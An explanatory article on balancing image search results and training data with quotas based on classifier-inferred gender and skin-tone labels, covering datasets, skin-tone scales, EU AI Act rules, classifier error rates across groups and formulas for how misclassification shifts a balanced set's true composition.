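# Balancing image sets with inferred gender and skin-tone labels, and how classifier errors affect the result

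## What it means to balance a set of images on inferred labels

Image search engines, photo libraries and the builders of training data for AI models often have to choose a small number of images (the selected set) from a very large collection (the pool). Each image in the pool has a relevance score for how well it fits the query, and the simplest rule takes the n images with the highest scores. When the query concerns people ("nurse", "chief executive"), the highest-scoring images may mostly show one group, and the selected set then over-represents that group.

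Balancing a set of images means adding a rule about how many may come from each group, such as women and men, or people with lighter and darker skin. Applying the rule requires a group label for every image, but image collections rarely have such labels. A common solution is to use the guesses of a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. These guesses are called inferred labels. Labels that human annotators assign by looking at the images are called perceived labels, and they usually serve as the reference for checking the inferred ones.

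Much of the research starts from a study of Google image results from July 2013. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, downloaded the top 100 image results for each of 96 occupations and asked three crowd workers to label the gender of the people in each image. After dropping search terms with too few people or too little agreement, they compared 45 occupations with US labour statistics. Later papers quote the example of chief executives. Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, give the figures as 28% women among US chief executives and 10% in the top 100 results, while the University of Washington's press release for the study, *Who's a CEO?* (2015), gives 27% and 11%.

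Chief executives were an extreme case. In nearly half of the occupations, women's share of the images was within five percentage points of their share of the job. For a job with equal numbers of women and men, the fitted model predicted that women would make up about 45% of the images. Kay and colleagues also found signs that the results exaggerated each job's existing majority, although the statistical evidence was borderline (p = 0.06). Pew Research Center (2018) later made a similar comparison using machine vision instead of crowd workers, and again found women somewhat under-represented in most jobs.

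Kay and colleagues also tested whether skewed results change what people believe. Participants estimated the share of women in a job, then estimated it again two weeks later, immediately after viewing a manipulated page of results. The page accounted for about 7% of the second estimate, and the participant's earlier opinion accounted for most of the rest. The effect is small, and the experiment did not track it over time.

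### The selection problem

Mehrotra and Celis (2021), in *Mitigating Bias in Set Selection with Noisy Protected Attributes*, give the task a general form. The pool holds m images. Image i has a relevance score $w_i \ge 0$, and the variable $x_i$ equals 1 if the image enters the selected set and 0 if it does not. A balance constraint gives every group g a lower bound $L_g$ and an upper bound $U_g$ on its number of images. The problem is then

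$$\max \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i = n \quad \text{and} \quad L_g \le \sum_{i \in g} x_i \le U_g \ \text{ for every group } g.$$

The goal is to find the set of n images with the greatest total relevance among those that respect the bounds. If the two bounds for each group are equal, the constraint becomes a quota, which fixes the exact number of images from each group.

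Suppose a pool contains four images of men, with relevance scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.88, and two images of women, with scores of 0.85 and 0.80. Selecting the four highest-scoring images gives four images of men and a total relevance of 3.66. A quota of two men and two women replaces the two lower-scoring images of men with the two images of women, and the total falls to 3.53. A quota can never raise the total, because it only removes options. How much it reduces the total depends on how far down the ranking the missing group's images begin.

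When every image belongs to exactly one group, it is easy to find the best set that meets the quotas by ranking each group separately and taking the required number from the top. With several attributes, separate quotas don't control how the attributes combine. For example, a set of five light-skinned women and five dark-skinned men can meet both a gender quota and a skin-tone quota without including any dark-skinned women. Controlling the combinations requires defining each one as a group with its own bounds.

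### Equal and proportional representation

The formula does not specify the bounds. Equal representation takes the same number of images from every group, while proportional representation matches each group's share of the selected set to its share of a reference population. *Fair k-Center Clustering for Data Summarization* (Kleindessner, Awasthi and Morgenstern, 2019) illustrates both with the query "CEO". If 70% of chief executives are men and the page has room for ten images, proportional representation requires three women. Equal representation requires five, on the argument that gender is irrelevant to being a chief executive.

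Kay and colleagues had described the same choice as one between a "reality" model and a "balanced" model, and declined to recommend either. In their experiments, people rated a page of results more highly when its gender mix matched the job's stereotype, so an evenly split page may look worse to users, at least at first. Many pictures of female construction workers were sexualised caricatures, and raters generally found images that went against a job's stereotype slightly less professional. A quota covers only the number of images, not how they portray people, so a page can meet it with pictures unsuitable for a presentation.

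Proportional representation also requires choosing which population to match. For a search engine, it could be the workforce of one country, the workforce of the world, or the pool itself. The same choice arises in image generation. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) measures generated images against a chosen reference population. Its example is the prompt "2022 FIFA World Cup athlete", where a lack of women should not count against the system because the players at that tournament were men. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) makes the target an explicit setting, which can be uniform (a share of 1/m for each of m groups), follow estimated real-world proportions, or fall between the two. Selection requires the same decision about the target, though it divides up existing images rather than prompts. Selection is harder when the reference is an unlabelled pool,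 because the pool's true composition is unknown and the target itself has to come from inferred labels.

### An example with known labels

Kleindessner and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration of a constraint at work, using a pool small enough to inspect by eye. They sought a four-image summary of 14 photographs of medical doctors, seven women and seven men. Their criterion was coverage, which takes the place of relevance in the formula above. The k-center method tries to choose k images so that the greatest distance from any image in the pool to its nearest chosen image is as small as possible. The standard procedure starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adds the image farthest from those already chosen. They measured distance using a simple description of each picture's local visual patterns, which has no direct connection with gender.

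All four summaries in the demonstration contained three or four women, although the pool was evenly split. A random draw of four from these 14 images would contain three or more women about 28% of the time, so a single lopsided summary would mean little, and even four are more an illustration than a measurement. Still, they show that a selected set can be skewed even when the pool is balanced, and that the skew can favour women.

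The constrained version lets the user set how many women and how many men the summary should have. It first runs the standard procedure. If one group has too many places, the algorithm swaps its surplus images for images of the other group in the same cluster, which is the part of the pool closest to the image being replaced. If a surplus remains after every possible swap, the algorithm chooses again within the clusters that contain only the over-represented group and gives the leftover places to the other group. With two groups, the greatest distance in the result is at most five times the smallest possible with the same quotas. In tests on simulated data and census records, the greatest distances for the constrained and unconstrained versions were of the same order of magnitude. The labels were known throughout, so the summary of doctors is guaranteed to have the requested numbers of women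 and men.

### Filling in missing labels

Images on the web seldom come with such labels, and Mehrotra and Celis consider it unviable to label them all. Kay and colleagues needed about 28,800 judgements, three for each of some 9,600 images, to cover only 96 searches. By comparison, *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) reports that the image-sharing site Pinterest holds more than 11 billion saved items.

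Human labels also have gaps. In the 2013 results, crowd workers reached a majority on only 64% of the firefighter images, largely because many showed dark silhouettes in uniform. Hairdressers were also excluded, since most of the pictures included a client and the labels did not show which person was which. A label from an image also records how someone looks, which may differ from how that person identifies. Celis and Keswani accept this limit deliberately because, in their view, a page of male-presenting chief executives lacks diversity for the viewer, whatever the gender identity of the people in it.

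In 2015 Kay and colleagues expected automatic gender classification to match human annotators soon. If it did, the missing labels would cease to be an obstacle, and the quota could run on inferred labels in three steps:

1. Classify. A pre-trained classifier assigns a group to the person in every image of the pool.
2. Split. The pool falls into parts, one for each inferred label.
3. Select. Within each part, the images with the highest relevance scores fill that group's quota.

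Celis and Keswani implemented this procedure under the name AUTOLABEL, as a baseline for their own method. To select 50 images, it takes the 25 most relevant images labeled "male" and the 25 most relevant labeled "female". *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* (2023) proposes a nearly identical procedure for image search with text queries, taking half of the K results from each gender. The labels come either from a small classifier trained on images of known gender, or from comparing each image with the words "man" and "woman" in a model that represents text and images in a common form.

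Scoring the whole pool for relevance before splitting it by group keeps the best images of each group available. Balancing the pool first would discard some images before they are scored for relevance.

The third step guarantees how many images carry each label. If the quota is 25 women, the selected set will contain 25 images that the classifier labelled as women, but how many of them show women depends on how often the classifier is right. *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* states that its method keeps bias low "as long as gender predictions" are accurate.

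### Where the approach is in use

Search is the most visible application. Silva and colleagues describe a live system at Pinterest that uses a "visual skin tone signal" to diversify search results, related products and the first page that new users see. The system runs only for certain subjects, chiefly beauty and fashion, because skin tone is irrelevant to a search for furniture. Their main measure is the share of queries for which every range of skin tones appears at least once among the top k results. This is a much weaker requirement than a quota, since one image from each range satisfies it. They also point out that choosing among existing images cannot make up for groups that the collection lacks. The formula has no solution when the lower bound for a group exceeds the number of available images of that group.

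Summarizing a collection of images poses the same problem, but without a ranking. The aim is to choose a small set that represents the whole collection, as with the 14 doctors.

Training data is a third setting, and there the selected set can be almost as large as the pool. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, balanced the data for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. Their algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching or M4, gives each image–caption pair a weight q between 0 and 1 and samples the data according to these weights. Let s equal 1 if a pair has a given group label and 0 otherwise, and let π be the target share of that group. The weights must then satisfy

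$$\left|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s - \pi)]\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for a small tolerance ε, which brings the group's weighted share close to π. A similar condition removes the link between gender and occupation, so that "pilot", for instance, occurs equally often with each gender. About 90% of the data remained, the highest rate at which the constraints could still hold.

Both the gender and the occupation labels in M4 are inferred. One set comes from an image classifier and another from matching words in the captions. The two sets can conflict. For example, the image classifier returned "perceived woman" for a picture whose caption described a sleeping male doctor. M4 keeps both sets and balances on all combinations of them. To test the effect, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used separate datasets with annotated perceived gender. In one comparison, they showed a model a man and a woman and asked which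 had a given job. For the most lopsided occupation, balancing reduced the gap between the two genders from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one dataset and from 28.4 to 20.5 on another. Most of the association remained, and they recommend combining balancing with other measures.

*D3G* (Hickmon, 2025) also addresses demographic imbalance in CLIP, but it does so when classifying a photograph, not by selecting images or balancing training data. It generates extra pictures from prompts that name different races, genders or ages, and blends them into its description of each possible answer. It uses inferred labels only in its evaluation, where the FairFace classifier supplied race, gender and age labels for the test photographs. These came from a set of 2,000 images of people in ten professions. With prompts that named a race, accuracy at telling seven racial groups apart rose from 28.2% to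 32.3%. Because FairFace supplied the reference answers, this accuracy measures agreement between two automatic systems, and FairFace's errors could raise or lower it.

### The Occupations dataset and CelebA

Two image collections with human labels can be used to compare an inferred quota with what annotators see. Celis and Keswani built the Occupations dataset as an update of the 2013 collection. It contains the top 100 Google image results, from December 2019, for the same 96 jobs. Three crowd workers labelled the gender and skin tone of the main person in each image, and the majority label became the reference label. Across pairs of workers with enough images in common, the mean kappa was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate agreement, so the reference labels are somewhat noisy.

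Only about 61% of the images had a gender label, 35% male and 26% female. The rest showed no suitable person or left the workers undecided. For skin tone, the workers used the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, and a majority agreed on a type for only about 40% of the images. After Celis and Keswani merged types 1–3 into "fair" and types 4–6 into "dark", 62% had a label, 52% fair and 10% dark. The increase suggests that many disagreements were between neighbouring types. Images of dark-skinned women made up 3% of the whole dataset.

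Women accounted for 45% of the people with a gender label, up from 37% in 2013. An average near 50% is possible even if the results for one job show only men and those for another show only women. Celis and Keswani therefore count anti-stereotypical images, which show women in the 52 jobs that mostly employ men, or men in the other 44. With equal representation, the share of these images would be 50% for every job. It averaged about 30% in the 2019 results, up from 21% or 22% in 2013, and for 35 of the 96 jobs the top 100 images included no anti-stereotypical image of a dark-skinned person.

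CelebA consists of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, with labels for facial attributes such as smiling or wearing glasses. The labels include whether the person is male, but not skin tone. Celis and Keswani used 37 of the attributes as queries and selected images from a test set of 19,962.

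## Choosing the groups and the classifier

Setting a quota on inferred labels first requires choosing which groups to count and which classifier will label the images. These choices are linked because most classifiers can return only the categories in their training data.

### Perceived gender and gender identity

A gender label inferred from an image records perceived gender, not gender identity, which is a person's own sense of their gender. Perceived gender is adequate for balancing a page of search results if the aim is to change what viewers see. It is less adequate when the result affects the people pictured, as in a directory of professionals, where a wrong label could exclude someone.

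Most gender classifiers return only "man" or "woman". They therefore label a non-binary person as one or the other, depending on face, hair and clothes, so no choice of quotas can ensure that non-binary people appear in the set. They may also give a transgender person the wrong label. Celis and Keswani cite a study by Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, who found that commercial face-analysis tools performed poorly on transgender people and could not return a non-binary label.

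The restriction to two genders begins with the training data. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) developed a method for auditing face datasets in *Fairness is in the details*. Their annotators sorted every face into two genders, and they regret the lack of datasets with more. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) listed "other" as a gender in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, but lacked the data to include it in the dataset they built. More data would solve only part of the problem, since non-binary people have no particular appearance for a classifier to detect. An "undecided" label at least avoids forcing every ambiguous image into one of two groups.

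### Skin-tone scales

Most research on skin tone uses one of two scales. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced the first in 1975 to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. It began with four types for white skin and later gained two for brown and black skin. Ellis Monk's scale, from 2019, has ten tones based on perceived colour. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) prefer the Monk scale because it describes appearance, and they cite research in which people from marginalised communities found the Fitzpatrick scale less representative. Lafargue and colleagues chose the Fitzpatrick scale for its medical definition and wide use, and because ten shades are hard to separate into groups. Their non-expert annotators still rarely agreed fully on types III and IV, so the researchers merged the two.

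The Monk scale makes more sense for balancing images, since a photograph doesn't show how skin reacts to the sun. However, a finer scale leaves more room for disagreement. Matias and colleagues had one expert label 3,564 people on the Monk scale and two more annotators label 1,000 of them. On average, pairs of annotators chose the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone of each other 88% of the time. They also largely agreed on who was lighter or darker.

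Merging skin tones removes many of these disagreements. When Celis and Keswani merged the six Fitzpatrick types into "fair" and "dark", many more images received an agreed label. Before the merger, types 4, 5 and 6 each accounted for about 2% of the images. A quota for "dark" does not distinguish among these three types, so images of type 4 alone can fill it, and people with the darkest skin may be missing from a set that meets its target. The choice between types 3 and 4 also decides which group an image is placed in, although the two types are adjacent on the scale.

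*Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) gives a medical example of how broad groups can hide differences in accuracy. Across three classifiers, the accuracy gap between groups was 5.1 to 8.1 percentage points with three skin-tone groups and 10.3 to 11.5 points with six. Part of the increase is arithmetic, because the average of a merged group always lies between the averages of its parts, but the broad groups still hid real differences in measured accuracy. Annotating on the full scale and merging groups afterwards makes it possible to check for such differences.

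A skin-tone label can describe either the person or the picture. Matias and colleagues note that someone with the darkest Monk tone can look like tone 3 in very strong light, and they give all images of one person the same label. A viewer sees only the picture, so a quota intended to change what viewers see might need a separate label for each image. A person's own choice of Monk tone can also differ from a computed one, as it did for some of the 45 participants in *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026), whose tones were computed from photographs taken in frontal light. The paper attributes the differences to bias and ambiguity in human perception. But the Monk scale is a scale of perceived colour, so the computed tone isn't necessarily correct.

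### Continuous labels

Skin tone can also be a number instead of a category. The individual typology angle (ITA) combines two colour measurements from an area of skin, its lightness L* and its position b* between blue and yellow:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

A higher angle generally means lighter skin. Lafargue and colleagues found a clear correlation with Fitzpatrick types, but the same angle could correspond to several types. Matias and colleagues object that the formula ignores the red–green part of colour and produces systematic errors. L* also changes with the lighting, which makes the angle less reliable for photographs taken in uncontrolled light.

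Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balacing Beyond Discrete Categories*, propose continuous labels for ethnicity. A classifier gives every image a score for each of four groups (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian). If $s^{y}_{ji}$ is the score for group y of image i of person j, then the score for the whole group is

$$ES_y = \frac{1}{N_y}\sum_{j=1}^{N_y}\frac{1}{M_j}\sum_{i=1}^{M_j}s^{y}_{ji},$$

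where $M_j$ is the number of images of person j and $N_y$ is the number of people in the group. The simplest version of the method finds the group with the lowest score, removes the lowest-scoring person from it, and repeats. Neto and colleagues removed between 3.5% and 50% of the people in face-recognition training data in this way. Models trained on the remaining images showed less bias than models trained on sets of similar size with equal numbers from each group.

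This method is poorly suited to a page of search results. A low score may mean that the photograph is blurred, the label is wrong or the person's appearance fits several groups. Removing low scorers leaves faces with more pronounced ethnic traits. That may help to train a face-recognition model, but in a selected set it would favour people who look "typical" of their group.

### Whether to infer the labels at all

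Some objections to inferred labels would remain even if the classifier were always right. The people pictured usually have no say in being sorted by gender or skin tone. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, according to European Commission guidelines, systems can infer sensitive information from biometric data without a person's knowledge, which can lead to discrimination and undermine privacy and dignity. Biometric data here means data about the body or behaviour, such as facial features. In 2021 two European data protection bodies called for a general ban on using AI to automatically recognise human features in public spaces.

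A wrong gender label can be insulting, particularly to a transgender person, and when a quota relies on that label, the error also helps determine who appears in the image set. If the errors mostly affect one group, balancing can disadvantage the people it was meant to help. Celis and Keswani give this risk of added bias as a reason to avoid inferred labels.

The usual reply is that people must measure an imbalance before they can correct it. Matias and colleagues acknowledge that classifying skin tone is sensitive, but consider it necessary for measuring who is represented. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act, likewise describes detecting and correcting bias as a "substantial public interest".

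This argument is stronger for measurement than for selection. Estimating the share of women in a pool only requires labeling a random sample and reporting the total, while a quota requires a label for every candidate image. Deleting the labels after selection would reduce the risk of later misuse but wouldn't answer the objection about consent.

### What EU law allows

Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act prohibits systems that use biometric data to sort individual people by race, political views, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender isn't on the list. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers inferring race but not sorting by skin colour. A classifier that returns a Monk tone therefore carries less legal risk than one that returns "Black" or "East Asian", even if both are used to fill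 the same quota.

The ban also exempts labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The guidelines mention labelling data so that AI systems learn from a representative sample, which closely matches balancing training data. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a search engine that labels people to arrange its results.

A system that the Act doesn't ban may still face other rules. Recital 16 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines biometric categorisation to include sorting people by sex or age. Systems that infer characteristics protected under Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, count as high-risk if the Act doesn't prohibit them. Article 9 covers racial and ethnic origin but not gender. The EU's highest court has held that processing data in a way that reveals protected information counts as processing that information,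 so skin-tone labels could fall under Article 9 if they reveal someone's racial origin. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the relationship between the two laws unclear and calls for further guidance.

The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The permission applies only in exceptional cases and where the processing is strictly necessary. One condition, according to the law firm DLA Piper, is that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not effectively achieve the same purpose.

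The amendment concerns bias that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, or that leads to unlawful discrimination. Its example is software that assesses applications for public permits. The operator of an image search engine would have to show that an unbalanced page of results is comparably serious. Only part of the AI Act applies so far. It takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

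### Types of classifier

The traditional tool uses a face detector to find each face and crop the image around it, then a classifier to label the crop. FairFace, a classifier trained on a face dataset of the same name, works this way. Lafargue and colleagues chose it for gender and age because it was the most accurate method they tried, although it sometimes detected unwanted faces in the background. In a photograph of a nurse with a patient, the detector may find both faces, so the program needs a rule for choosing one, such as taking the largest.

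A second option is to train a small classifier on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a large pre-trained model computes from an image, and similar images get similar lists. Because the large model already extracts general visual features, the small classifier needs relatively few labelled examples to learn how those features relate to the groups. For skin type, Lafargue and colleagues used embeddings of 1,000 or 2,048 numbers and added the ITA and other colour measurements. This approach suits categories that have no ready-made classifier.

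Vision-language models such as CLIP can assign labels without any additional training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. They convert images and texts into vectors in the same space, so that a picture lies close to a text that describes it. The user writes one text prompt for each group, for instance "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man". The model compares the image vector $u$ with each prompt vector $v_g$, and the closest prompt supplies the label. A common formula turns the similarities into scores that add up to 1:

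$$p(g \mid \text{image}) = \frac{\exp(\tau\cos(u,v_g))}{\sum_h\exp(\tau\cos(u,v_h))}$$

Here cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ controls how strongly the scores favour the closest prompt. Changing the categories only requires writing new prompts, but the labels can depend on the wording and may also depend on the scene. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that CLIP models link occupations with gender, so a cockpit or a nurse's uniform could influence the gender label. Such errors would be particularly harmful because they would mostly affect the anti-stereotypical images that a quota is supposed to find.

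Multimodal chat models can take an image with a written instruction and return a label, a confidence score or "unknown". Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, tested this on 263 profiles from the social network X. GPT-4o received each user's names, self-description, three posts and profile picture. It matched the annotators' gender labels for 98% of the profiles and their race labels for 85%.

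Those figures are weak evidence of how well models label images without text. GPT-5 reached 97% for gender and 80% for race from the text alone, and names by themselves gave 94% for gender. Yang and colleagues also excluded profiles with unclear gender or race, so the test omitted the hardest cases. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

### Images without a detectable face

A two-stage tool can't label an image in which it finds no face. The person may be turned away, masked, very small or in silhouette, or the image may show only equipment. Human annotators also left many images in the Occupations dataset without a gender label, for example because the image was a cartoon, hid the person's features or showed several main people. A procedure that splits the pool into only "male" and "female" must drop these images or force a label onto them.

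Dropping images with no visible face can distort the selection. If masks and helmets are common in a job, the remaining images will favour posed portraits, which may have a different gender mix. Forcing a label on these images creates errors, because a two-way classifier returns "man" or "woman" even for a picture of an empty office. A separate "no label" group avoids both problems, as long as the balance constraint specifies how many of its images may enter the selected set. A multimodal model may be able to use hair, clothing or posture when the face is hidden, but the label then relies more on stereotypes.

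### Gender errors in different groups

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on portraits of parliamentarians, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that a 2019 follow-up audit found much smaller gaps after the companies had updated their products, so the original figures shouldn't be used as error rates for current tools.

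The October 2025 audit by Bahiru and colleagues checked whether five widely used face training datasets covered every age, gender and racial group, and how evenly they covered the combinations. They measured evenness by dividing the share of the smallest combination by the share of the largest, so 1 means perfect balance. FairFace and UTKFace scored highest, but both lacked some groups, including children under three and people over 70. Bahiru and colleagues then built BalancedFace from these two datasets and others, aiming to equalise 189 combinations of age, race and gender.

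The datasets were compared by training the same kind of small classifier on each. The results below are the percentages of people in each group who received the correct gender label.

| Group | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White women | 83.0 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| White men | 80.1 | 74.7 | 76.0 |
| Black women | 55.0 | 65.0 | 72.1 |
| Black men | 92.5 | 75.8 | 73.5 |
| Southeast Asian women | 86.5 | 80.7 | 79.0 |
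| Southeast Asian men | 65.0 | 70.3 | 71.5 |

When trained on UTKFace, the classifier labelled 45% of Black women as men and 35% of Southeast Asian men as women. A single error rate for "women" would miss this pattern. Training on BalancedFace reduced the largest accuracy gap between racial groups of women to 8.9 percentage points, from 19.5 with FairFace. The gap narrowed partly because accuracy fell for the groups that had done best, and overall accuracy also fell slightly. Age also mattered. Among people in their sixties, the FairFace-trained classifier was right for 57.9% of women and 88.4% of men, and training on BalancedFace raised the figure for women only to 63.2%.

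These numbers are more useful for comparing training data than for estimating how accurate a good classifier can be. The researchers left most of the pre-trained network unchanged, which may explain the low accuracy even for white men. Each dataset also had its own test portion, so the three classifiers appear to have been tested on different images. Some of the differences in accuracy could therefore come from the test images instead of the training data.

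### Skin-tone errors

Skin tone is harder to classify than gender. Matias and colleagues developed a classifier, SkinToneNet, using about four fifths of their 42,313 images with Monk labels, and tested it on the rest. On the test images, which showed people absent from the training images, it assigned the exact tone 43% of the time and came within one tone 87% of the time. Random guessing would achieve about 10% and 28%. SkinToneNet's labels matched the reference labels about as closely as the annotators' labels matched one another, which suggests that ambiguity in the labels causes many of the errors.

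SkinToneNet worked best on the full image rather than an isolated area of skin. The surroundings may help it separate skin colour from the colour of the light. Very bright, dark or tinted photographs still caused errors, as did hair and glasses combined with other obstructions.

Using fewer categories doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A two-tone classifier was right for 89% of the images in the dataset of Matias and colleagues, but for only 53% to 60% in four other image sets, where guessing would give 50%. A quota on "lighter" and "darker" that relied on this classifier could be close to random on a new collection.

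### Why published accuracy may not transfer

A classifier's published error rate may not hold for a new pool, because the images can differ from those in the test. Face datasets often consist of clear portraits, while image search also returns distant figures, uniforms and group scenes. Researchers may also exclude ambiguous people from test sets, as Yang and colleagues did. The first experiments with inferred quotas used two image collections, and the classifier's error rate was 30% on one and 5% on the other.

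A classifier can be less accurate on images from a new source, even if the categories stay the same. SkinToneNet's exact accuracy was 43% on its own test set, but 40% on MSTE, 27% on FACET and 26% on Casual Conversations v2. The size of the drop is therefore hard to predict from accuracy on the original test set.

A classifier's published accuracy can be inflated if the test includes people who were also in the training data. Matias and colleagues first split their dataset at random by image, so pictures of the same person could appear in both sets. SkinToneNet then reached an average accuracy of 90.5% across the ten tones. On people who were absent from the training data, the same model achieved only 35.6%, apparently because it had learned to associate particular people with their labels. A published test is more informative if it kept all images of each person in either the training set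 or the test set.

The mix of groups also affects accuracy. Among the Occupations images with a skin-tone label, 52 show fair skin for every 10 that show dark skin. A classifier that labelled them all "fair" would be 84% accurate but would never identify a dark-skinned person.

### Building a confusion matrix

The safest approach is to measure the errors on a random sample of the pool itself. Several annotators label each image without seeing the classifier's output, and the majority label becomes the reference. The classifier then labels the same images. A confusion matrix counts every combination of reference label and inferred label. In this invented example, the sample contains 400 images:

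| Reference label | Inferred "woman" | Inferred "man" | No label | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Woman | 96 | 18 | 6 | 120 |
| Man | 12 | 216 | 12 | 240 |
| Unclear or no person | 4 | 8 | 28 | 40 |
| **Total** | **112** | **242** | **46** | **400** |

The first row shows that the classifier found 96 of the 120 women, or 80%, and labelled another 18 as men. It found 90% of the men. The first column shows the precision of the label "woman". Of the 112 images given that label, 96 showed women, or about 86%. Leaving out the third row would raise this figure to 89% and hide the errors on images without a clear person.

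The sample also limits how precisely these rates are known. For a share p measured on n images, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the 120 women in the example, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. Estimates for small groups require a much larger random sample. Images of dark-skinned women made up 3% of the Occupations dataset, so 400 random images would include only about 12 of them, and an estimate of 80% would have a margin of roughly 23 points. Finding 100 such images would require a random sample of about 3,300.

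Drawing extra images from those the classifier assigned to the rare group reduces this effort. The sample must still include images with other inferred labels, because some of them show members of the rare group whom the classifier missed. Weighting each sampled image by the inverse of its probability of being drawn then restores the proportions of the pool. A separate matrix for each type of query is also useful, because a classifier that works well on portraits of executives may do badly on firefighters in helmets.

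## How classification errors change the true make-up of a balanced set

The effect of classification errors on a balanced set depends on the error rates in a confusion matrix, how common each group is in the pool, and how many images the quota takes from each label. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026), which deals with inferred race in statistical audits, explains that misclassification moves people between categories, so each labelled group is a mixture of true groups. A quota draws a fixed number of images from each of these mixtures.

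### The composition formula

Suppose a classifier labels every image in the pool either "woman" or "man". Assume for now that relevance is unrelated both to a person's gender and to whether the label is correct. The most relevant images with a given label then have, on average, the same true mix as all the images with that label. Four numbers are needed:

- P is the true share of women among images labelled "woman", which is the precision of that label.
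- Q is the true share of women among images labelled "man".
- c is the share of the pool labelled "woman".
- t is the share of the selected set that the quota gives to images labelled "woman".

Women can enter the set under either label, so their true share of it is

$$S = tP + (1-t)Q.$$

Their true share of the pool, π, follows the same pattern, with c in place of t: π = cP + (1 − c)Q. Subtracting one from the other gives the change that the quota causes:

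$$S - \pi = (t-c)(P-Q).$$

The factor t − c is the change in the share of images labeled as women, and P − Q measures how well the labels distinguish women from men. With perfect labels, P is 1 and Q is 0, so the true share of women changes by the same amount as the labeled share. If the labels are random, P equals Q, and a quota has no effect on the true share on average.

Tests of classifiers usually report accuracy for each group instead of P and Q. Let $a_w$ be the share of women whom the classifier labels correctly and $a_m$ the same share for men. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, use these rates to model the labelled share of a collection:

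$$c = \pi a_w + (1-\pi)(1-a_m).$$

The other two numbers follow from it: $P = \pi a_w / c$ and $Q = \pi(1-a_w)/(1-c)$.

A pool of 1,000 images might contain 200 of women and 800 of men. A classifier that is right for 95% of each group labels 190 women and 40 men "woman", so the share of women among images with that label (P) is 190/230, or about 0.83. The other 770 images include 10 women, so the share of women among images labeled "man" (Q) is about 0.01. Drawing equal numbers from the two labels then produces a set with about 42% women. If the classifier is right for only 70% of each group, it labels 140 women and 240 men "woman". P falls to 0.37, Q rises to 0.10, and the set has about 23% women, only slightly more than the pool's 20%. Because the pool has four times as many men as women, a 30% error rate mislabels more men than the number of women the classifier labels correctly.

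A larger quota can make up for some errors. To reach a true share s, the quota for the label "woman" must be

$$t = \frac{s-Q}{P-Q}.$$

With the 95% classifier, giving 60% of the places to images labelled "woman" yields a set that is half women. With the 70% classifier, even a set of only images labelled "woman" would be just 37% women, so no quota on these labels can make the set half women. The adjustment also requires good estimates of P and Q, which only a sample with human labels can provide.

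The formula gives an average, and individual sets vary around it. In the example with 95% accuracy, about 95% of random sets of 100 images would contain between 37 and 47 women. This range accounts for the fact that an image can enter the set only once. *hyperFA*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) recommends accounting for this in rankings, especially when the selection is large compared with the pool.

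In the invented sample of 400 images in the previous section, 96 of the 112 images labelled "woman" show women, as do 18 of the 242 labelled "man". Drawing equal numbers of images from the two labels would give a set in which about 47% of images show women, 50% show men and 3% show no clear person.

### When equal quotas backfire

Equal quotas set t to one half. If women are the minority and the labels are informative (P is greater than Q), the quotas lower women's share exactly when more than half of the pool is labelled "woman". In that case, the quotas reduce the number of images with that label even though women are under-represented.

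Suppose P = 0.6, Q = 0.1 and c = 0.6. These values correspond to a classifier that finds 90% of the women in a pool but also labels 40% of the men "woman". Women make up 40% of this pool, but equal quotas produce a set with only 35% women. In a simulation by Mehrotra and Celis with a similar pattern of errors, the constraint also made the selected set less balanced.

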